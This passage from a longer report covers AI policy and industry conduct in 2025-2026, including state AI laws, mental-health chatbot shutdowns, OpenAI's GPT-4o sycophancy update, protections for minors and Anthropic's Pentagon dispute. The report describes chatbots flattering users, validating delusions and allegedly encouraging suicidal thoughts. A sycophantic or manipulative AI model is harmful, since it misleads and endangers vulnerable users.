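In May 2025, while California and New York were writing these laws, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation, including these laws, for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption, and this case would have been unusual because Congress offered no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known the clause was in it and would have voted no if she had.

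Amodei criticised the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the *New York Times* on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt" because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and argued that it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a federal law that would make frontier AI companies publish how they test their models and how they reduce serious risks, and he was willing for it to replace state rules. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to support the ban.

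On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Amodei had asked for this outcome, but many others had also opposed the clause. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected, as had 17 Republican governors, who disliked losing power to Washington. Child safety groups and musicians worried about losing state protections against harmful chatbots and cloned voices.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, made the decisive moves. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, but abandoned it a day later, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She did not mention the catastrophic risks that worried Amodei. The margin of the vote also overstates the opposition, because senators who favoured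 a ban had little reason to vote for it once the compromise had collapsed. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Amodei's article made it harder to claim that all AI companies needed the ban, but the Senate would very probably have dropped it anyway.

Despite the victory, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit can discourage other states from passing one.

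### Favouring regulation but opposing a bill

The companies' best defence is that someone can want AI regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. Newsom took this position on SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" but complained that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees". That was an exaggeration by then, since the amended bill required only reasonable care. Other objections were more substantial. Federal agencies know far more than California does about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and companies can follow one national rule more cheaply than 50 different ones. Even Anthropic thought federal regulation would be better in theory, but it supported state action because it did not expect Congress to act in time.

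This defence is most convincing when a company says what kind of bill it would support and then supports one that fits. Anthropic largely did this when it proposed detailed amendments to SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53.

OpenAI opposed a state safety bill because it wanted federal rules instead. In the summer of 2024 it endorsed three federal bills, which dealt with the American AI safety institute, research computing and education, but would not have required OpenAI to make its models safer. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a federal partnership that would spare companies from state laws, but participation would be voluntary.

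Anthropic also gave up little by supporting SB 53. In its letter to legislators, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Anthropic would have had few new costs, while less careful competitors would have had to catch up. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. But a company trying to keep start-ups out of the market would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them from most of its duties. The law's text fits better with Anthropic's stated aim of stopping competition from eroding safety practices.

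### Spending on the 2026 elections

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with over $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), such groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promoted them. Stan described the groups as backed by OpenAI, but Leading the Future's money came from Brockman and investors in OpenAI, not from the company itself.

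Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was a larger commitment than a letter to a governor, but a small sum for a company raising billions. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees.

Bores became the main target after he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primary elections nationwide, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose him. These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. The spending against him may have contributed, but the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, also supported Lasher. Bores said the money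 had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million by 26 October, bringing the two networks' known total to at least $58.1 million, excluding Public First's general election spending and everything Meta spent. Bot Mutiny also cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. Sledge attributed the networks' change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties.

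The AI super PACs' biggest bet in the general election failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had an obvious interest in saying so, and Republicans can lose elections for many reasons unrelated to AI.

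## 2025 to 2026: warnings about chatbots and users' wellbeing

While legislators debated catastrophic risks, some builders worried more about chatbots' effects on individual users, and a few shut down their own products. The best-known case is Yara AI, a chatbot for mental health support, which Joe Braidwood shut down in November 2025.

### Yara AI

Braidwood had worked at several start-ups, including SwiftKey, which Microsoft bought for $250 million. He launched Yara in 2024 and brought in a clinical psychologist, Richard Stott, as co-founder. Lazzaro reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) that the company had less than $1 million, much of it the founders' own, and that its free app had users in the "low thousands". The founders cancelled a paid version before it launched.

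They had been fairly careful. Mental health professionals advised them, software filtered users' chats, and a second AI system monitored the first. They also avoided OpenAI's models because of their reputation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not.

Braidwood said nothing alarming ever happened on Yara; his fears came from events elsewhere. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide, and his parents alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had misused the product. Journalists were also reporting cases of "AI psychosis", in which people lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. Braidwood told Lazzaro that his reaction was "oh my god. I'm done" when OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that over a million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

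He still thought AI could help with everyday stress or poor sleep, but he wrote on LinkedIn that for someone in crisis it was "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." These users were hard to tell apart, because people who need clinical care may not realise it and a user's condition may change within months. Yara's team built one mode that offered emotional support and another that tried to get the user to human help as quickly as possible, but the second was useful only if the software detected when to switch to it.

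Braidwood doubted that it would. He said the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was "just not very good at longitudinal observation". A model bases each reply on the text it is given, usually the current conversation and some notes from earlier ones. Suppose a user mentions sleeping badly in the first week, skips a friend's birthday in the third, and says in the sixth that work no longer seems worth the effort. Each message looks ordinary, and the notes may well have left out the birthday. A therapist seeing the same person every week would have a better chance of noticing the decline.

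This may be a limit on what a small start-up could build rather than on AI in general. An app could record sleep and mood separately and alert a person when they worsened. A team at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot on people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reported that Therabot's users had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. But a human monitored every conversation in that trial, which a free app could hardly afford.

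Yara also closed partly because it had run out of money in July 2025. One venture capital fund was interested, but Braidwood said he could not in good conscience pitch to it while he had these worries. In August Illinois banned AI therapy, and investors then wanted proof that Yara would not "sleepwalk into liability". Lazzaro wrote in *What we can learn about mental health and product safety*, published in her newsletter Sage Loves Tech, that safety "wasn't the sole reason" for the closure. Some later accounts left this out. Failory's *Afraid of What He Built* (2025) said that Yara had "enough runway to keep going".

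Braidwood therefore gave up less through the closure than it seemed, because he lost a chance of investment and not a thriving business. But he could easily have blamed the market, as founders usually do. By calling the whole product category dangerous, he made it hard for himself to return to it. However, he now has a commercial interest in the subject, since his next company, Glacis, works on making AI safety more transparent.

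Braidwood also published the mode-switching technology, along with templates for putting stricter limits on popular chatbots, reasoning that people were using those chatbots for therapy anyway. He remained optimistic about AI for mental health but thought a health system or a nonprofit should run it.

### Other closures, and the companies that carried on

Luke Whiting and Max Ockner had closed a chatbot several months earlier, after seeing signs of distress among its users. According to Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe*, they used Anthropic's Claude to run characters on Instagram, including a tarot reader called Iris Winter. After a certain number of free messages, the bot asked for a few dollars. The founders had meant it as entertainment, but some users were close to homelessness, others mentioned thoughts of self-harm, and a few chatted incessantly. The project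 was tiny, so they probably gave up little by ending it.

Woebot, a therapy chatbot that opened in 2017, was much larger, and its maker had raised $123 million. When its closure was announced for 30 June 2025, Refractor's *Therapy shock* cited industry experts who thought safety problems were partly responsible. In Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025), the founder, Alison Darcy, instead blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had not explained how developers should test products that use large language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something that would not need FDA authorisation. ChatGPT's makers do not market it as a treatment, so they did not need authorisation either. In this case, regulation seems to have removed one of the more cautious products without affecting general-purpose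 chatbots.

Dot was a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. According to Wilkins in *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy*, Dot's founders announced in September 2025 that it would close the next month because their "Northstars" had diverged. They did not mention safety. There is no evidence that the closure was related to the lawsuits families had already brought against other chatbot companies over users' deaths.

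No larger company is known to have changed a product because of these closures. Slingshot, which makes AI for mental health, raised $93 million in the same month that Yara ran out of money, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*. Talkspace, an online therapy company, was building chatbots from a decade of its own records. In September 2026, International Business Times' *AI Tools For Mental Health Are Proliferating Everywhere* said the market had "exploded".

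The new state laws had more effect. Slingshot's app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois. Earkick stayed available there but changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Shastri reported maximum fines of $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada, which had passed a similar ban. However, both laws target products that claim to treat mental health, so people in Illinois who lost access to Ash could still use ChatGPT.

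### How many people become attached

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how people use ChatGPT emotionally. OpenAI became interested in the question after introducing a voice mode in 2024.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to check over 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence, without any person reading them. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of voice mode. Even among these heavy users, most people showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

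The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was an experiment. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Of the 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

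People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. At the same level of daily use, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but these advantages faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence.

The experiment does not prove that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers chose which participants got a chatbot with a voice and what they talked about, but participants decided how long to chat, and lonely people may simply have chatted more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the results provide little evidence about people such as the man who became convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical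 discovery. The *New York Times* analysed 300 hours of his conversations with ChatGPT that summer.

Still, OpenAI had helped publish evidence that a small group of its users might need protection. It was not yet using this research in its decisions about releasing models, which caused trouble a month later.

### The sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

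OpenAI improves a model by scoring its replies and training it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People often prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score, combined with other changes, weakened the score that had been limiting sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about the period. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises their harsher account, in which the team responsible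 for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and managers overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back.

The public complaints worked much faster. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April, three days after completing the release. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive during the 2023 board crisis, was among the critics. But ordinary users were posting thousands of screenshots of absurd flattery, and OpenAI says it acted on early usage and feedback. The rollback would very probably have happened without any warning from a builder.

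OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if its metrics looked good. It kept at least the first promise, publishing sycophancy results with GPT-5 that August. The staff who had objected before the earlier launch got a rule change, but only after the public had seen the behaviour that worried them.

The rollback did not solve the wider problem. Raine had died two weeks before the faulty update, while using an earlier version of GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These individual cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

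### Altman's unease and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, and many users hated it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examines 150 posts in Japanese and English from the next two days, in which people often described the model as a trusted partner or a boyfriend. By 10 August Altman had announced that GPT-4o would return, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

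Altman then posted on X about users' reliance on ChatGPT (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025). He thought most people could tell reality from fiction but "a small percentage cannot". He was more worried about subtler cases, such as users who felt better after each conversation while the chatbot nudged them away from their long-term wellbeing, or who wanted to use it less and felt unable to. He wrote that many people might soon trust ChatGPT with their most important decisions, which made him "uneasy". He stressed that these were his current thoughts, not company policy.

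In the post, Altman asked only that society and OpenAI "figure out" how to make this a benefit. He published it just after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, the model that users were most attached to. Removing a companion overnight can hurt people too, and Altman admitted that doing so had been a mistake. But the users who campaigned hardest for GPT-4o probably included many of those the research had identified as at risk. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the messages begging for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o", and that the model's stranger conversations scared him.

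OpenAI made ChatGPT safer that autumn. It worked with more than 170 clinicians on replies to users in distress, and published estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. In October, Altman said the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems and would relax some restrictions for adults. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reported that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, and that GPT-5 was not connecting with people emotionally.

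OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, but did not mention safety. The percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then, and Altman had pointed out in October 2025 that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some GPT-4o users tried to build their own versions.

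OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o. Several families had sued it over the model by the end of 2025, and the lawsuits continued after the withdrawal. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market and that the model had encouraged her 24-year-old daughter's suicidal thoughts, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). A company fighting such claims would be unlikely to say that it was withdrawing the product for safety, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about whether safety was a reason.

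### Protections for minors

Companies changed their products more for teenagers than for adults. The order of events suggests why.

| Date | Outside pressure | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and stricter limits for minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers within days |
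| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI says the same day that parental controls are coming |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies; bereaved parents testify to the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction on the day of the hearing and releases parental controls on 29 September |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; two senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces the day after the senators' proposal that under-18s will lose open-ended chat |
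| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | OpenAI extends age prediction to most markets |

Character.AI hosts millions of fictional characters that users can talk to. Its ban on open-ended chat for minors took full effect in late November 2025. This was the largest of these changes, because the company stopped offering part of its core product to a group that used it heavily. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's.

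OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. One weakness is that a teenager can unlink the accounts, though the parent is notified. Age prediction does not depend on the family, because ChatGPT estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. The Raines had asked the court to order parental controls and age checks, and OpenAI's measures closely matched those demands.

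The lawsuits were only one of the causes. OpenAI must have started some of these features before the Raines sued, because it could hardly have designed and built them in a month. It also had a commercial reason to identify minors. It said age prediction supported its plan for an adult version of ChatGPT with fewer restrictions.

California's law, SB 243, makes some of this compulsory. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is software, and take reasonable measures to stop it from showing the user sexual images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York had already passed a narrower law, which took effect in November 2025. The day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because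 he thought it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

Parents, their lawyers and child-safety groups had demanded these protections. Nearly every change came shortly after a lawsuit or a government inquiry. Builders' warnings may have made legislators more receptive, but they do not explain the timing. Grieving parents can also take the company to court, which worried engineers usually cannot do.

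### Kuyda and Suleyman

Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika, one of the first popular companion chatbots, and ran it for years. In a TED talk in late 2024, she said that AI companions might be the most dangerous technology people had ever created and could destroy civilisation if companies built them badly. She worried less about an AI attacking people than about companions so appealing that people would stop wanting each other's company, and about companies designing them to capture attention. She argued that well-built companions could relieve loneliness, and she wanted developers to measure whether users were flourishing instead of how long they stayed.

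Kuyda kept selling the product, which Wilkins estimated was bringing in about $14 million a year by 2025. Her warning did her little harm, and it made Replika look good by implying that the choice of company mattered enormously. Still, she may be right; the study by Fang and colleagues is consistent with her fear about heavy use but can't confirm it.

The evidence of a regulator's effect on Replika is better. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Replika removed erotic conversation for users everywhere at about the same time. Many users were distraught and said their companions' personalities had vanished, and in March Kuyda restored the feature for people who had joined before February. OpenAI went through much the same sequence with GPT-4o two years later. It should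 have expected this, because Kuyda's experience had been public since 2023.

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Microsoft's consumer AI business, published an essay on "seemingly conscious AI". He saw no evidence that any AI was conscious, but he thought that within two or three years developers could build one that seemed to be, by combining fluent language, long memory, an apparent personality and claims about its own feelings. He warned that some people would then form attachments to it, lose touch with reality or campaign for its legal rights. He asked companies not to suggest that their systems were conscious, and to design them to remind users regularly that they were not.

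His demand was specific enough to check, but other companies have not adopted it as a common standard. Anthropic moved in nearly the opposite direction. Days before the essay, it had let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models could be harmed. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude in which it treated the model's moral status as an open question. Anthropic's position has a reasonable basis, because if nobody knows how to test for consciousness, users couldn't learn whether a model is conscious from a denial it was trained to give.

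Microsoft's own conduct was mixed. In October 2025 Suleyman said the company would not build chatbots for erotica, shortly after OpenAI announced plans to allow it. The same day Microsoft introduced Mico, an animated character for its Copilot assistant that changes expression as the user talks. Mico is a cartoon blob and users can switch it off, but it was meant to make talking to Copilot feel more personal.

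In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions address disobedient AI, a different danger from the one in Suleyman's essay. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

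### Advertising and adult content in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. Explaining her decision in the *New York Times* two days later, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had no hidden motive. She argued that a company that earned money from advertisers would have a growing incentive to exploit that trust, as Facebook had, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself.

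OpenAI had published rules for advertising in ChatGPT in January. Advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and the company would not show advertisements to minors or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but worried about what would happen once the company depended on the revenue. In 2024, Altman had told an audience at Harvard that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that he saw it as a last resort.

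OpenAI's best argument for advertisements is that computing is expensive and most people will not pay for a subscription, so without advertisements they might get a worse model or none. Hitzig accepted that this was a real problem but proposed other solutions. Businesses that profited from AI could pay a surcharge to subsidise free access. If OpenAI did carry advertisements, an independent body could have binding power over how it used people's data, or users could control the data through a trust or cooperative.

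OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements and adopted none of these proposals. It had announced its rules more than three weeks before she left, so they were not a response to her. Anthropic promised that month to keep Claude free of advertising, but it did so before her article appeared and used the promise to mock OpenAI in a Super Bowl commercial. Her resignation was stronger evidence of concern than Altman's unease, since she gave up her job. But the advertisements were already running when she left, and OpenAI had plenty of other economists.

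Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, also opposed the company's planned adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tech Brew's *AI exits fuel doomsday fears*. In March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved erotic conversations indefinitely. Beiermeister had wanted this, but investors and other staff had also objected, and the company was dropping several side projects to concentrate on its main business.

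## Early 2026: Anthropic's limits on military use and its weakened pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Dario Amodei three days to drop Anthropic's limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Amodei refused, despite threats to punish the company. Also on 24 February, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it had first adopted in 2023. It dropped a general promise to pause if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic made this change for its own reasons, mainly competition.

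### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since late 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Anthropic did not object to military work in general, but it wanted to keep ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

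Amodei thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he did not think current models were reliable enough to control them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. He considered mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values however well the technology worked. He also argued that existing law did not prevent it. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

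A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have satisfied Amodei, and the Pentagon would offer nothing more. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Officials threatened to remove Claude from military systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". They also threatened to force the company to remove its limits under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. On 26 February he refused to remove the limits.

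### The Pentagon's case

According to Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He called the request to allow "all lawful purposes" a common-sense one that would stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

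Even if the Pentagon did not want these uses, it had reasonable grounds to object to the limits. Fortune (2026) noted that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot stop to negotiate a definition with a supplier. If one company could add its own limits, others could too. Elected leaders, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for military decisions. In court, the government also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a conflict if it thought the military had violated one of its limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once Claude was running on the military's classified systems.

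These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Amodei agreed it was free to do, but weaker reasons for the supply-chain label. Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

### What the refusal cost

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label on social media. Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

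The label threatened much more than Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, because many of its commercial customers also sold to the military. Company executives told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, though the company had an interest in making that estimate large. Anthropic also benefited from the dispute, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend and the publicity presumably helped with recruitment.

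Even so, Anthropic took a risk by refusing. The government had stated its threats before Amodei answered, and he could not have counted on a surge of new users. A company that had adopted the two limits only for show would probably have dropped them.

### OpenAI's contract and the employees

Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. They were in a more difficult position than the Google staff who opposed Project Maven in 2018, because their employers could now win the work that Anthropic was losing.

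Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, however, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. Its contract referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. OpenAI said it would also keep its own safeguards running and involve its own security-cleared staff. Critics replied that existing law allowed the purchases of personal data that worried Amodei.

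On 2 March Altman announced amendments to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. He admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

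The amendments closed much of the gap that Amodei had described four days earlier, and Altman acknowledged the criticism. Employees had pressed for such limits, but so had outside lawyers, and many users were deleting ChatGPT, so builders' objections were probably one of several causes. A contract term is stronger than a public promise because the parties can enforce it. But outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applies it, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as accidental.

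Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than OpenAI gave them. OpenAI had already amended the surveillance terms, and there is no sign that her departure led to further changes.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, acting in their personal capacities. In a parallel case, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) mentions briefs from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and the American Civil Liberties Union.

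### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair process before acting. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she also found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

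Lin relied partly on the government's own conduct. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and telling it "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing sensitive uses of the company's new model, Mythos. Officials who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to do either.

The other designation rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and challenges to such designations go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had been at war with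 Iran since 28 February.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that using Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by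 late November, so the second designation remained in force.

The military changed its supplier, but no public evidence shows that it changed what it does. Since 2012, a written Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Congress has not banned the data purchases that Amodei described. Removing Claude was also slow, and American forces reportedly kept using it in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement. The clearest effect that Anthropic's refusal had on military AI is the wording of OpenAI's contract.

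### What happened to the pause promise

The Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of conditional promises. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model could do more harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft, and would stop if that protection was not ready.

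| Version | Anthropic's words | When the company must pause or delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever its models outpace its safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | When a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs this standard, and the standard is not yet in place |
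| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |

In the last quotation, "them" refers to Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates these from what the company will do alone. Anthropic still promises, in two situations, to delay a model powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically. If it has a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it must delay until it matches them.

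Neither condition applies in the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from building such a model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not all its competitors would be safe, so it would have no duty to wait.

Anthropic had begun weakening its old promise before 2026. In 2023 it wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But a footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

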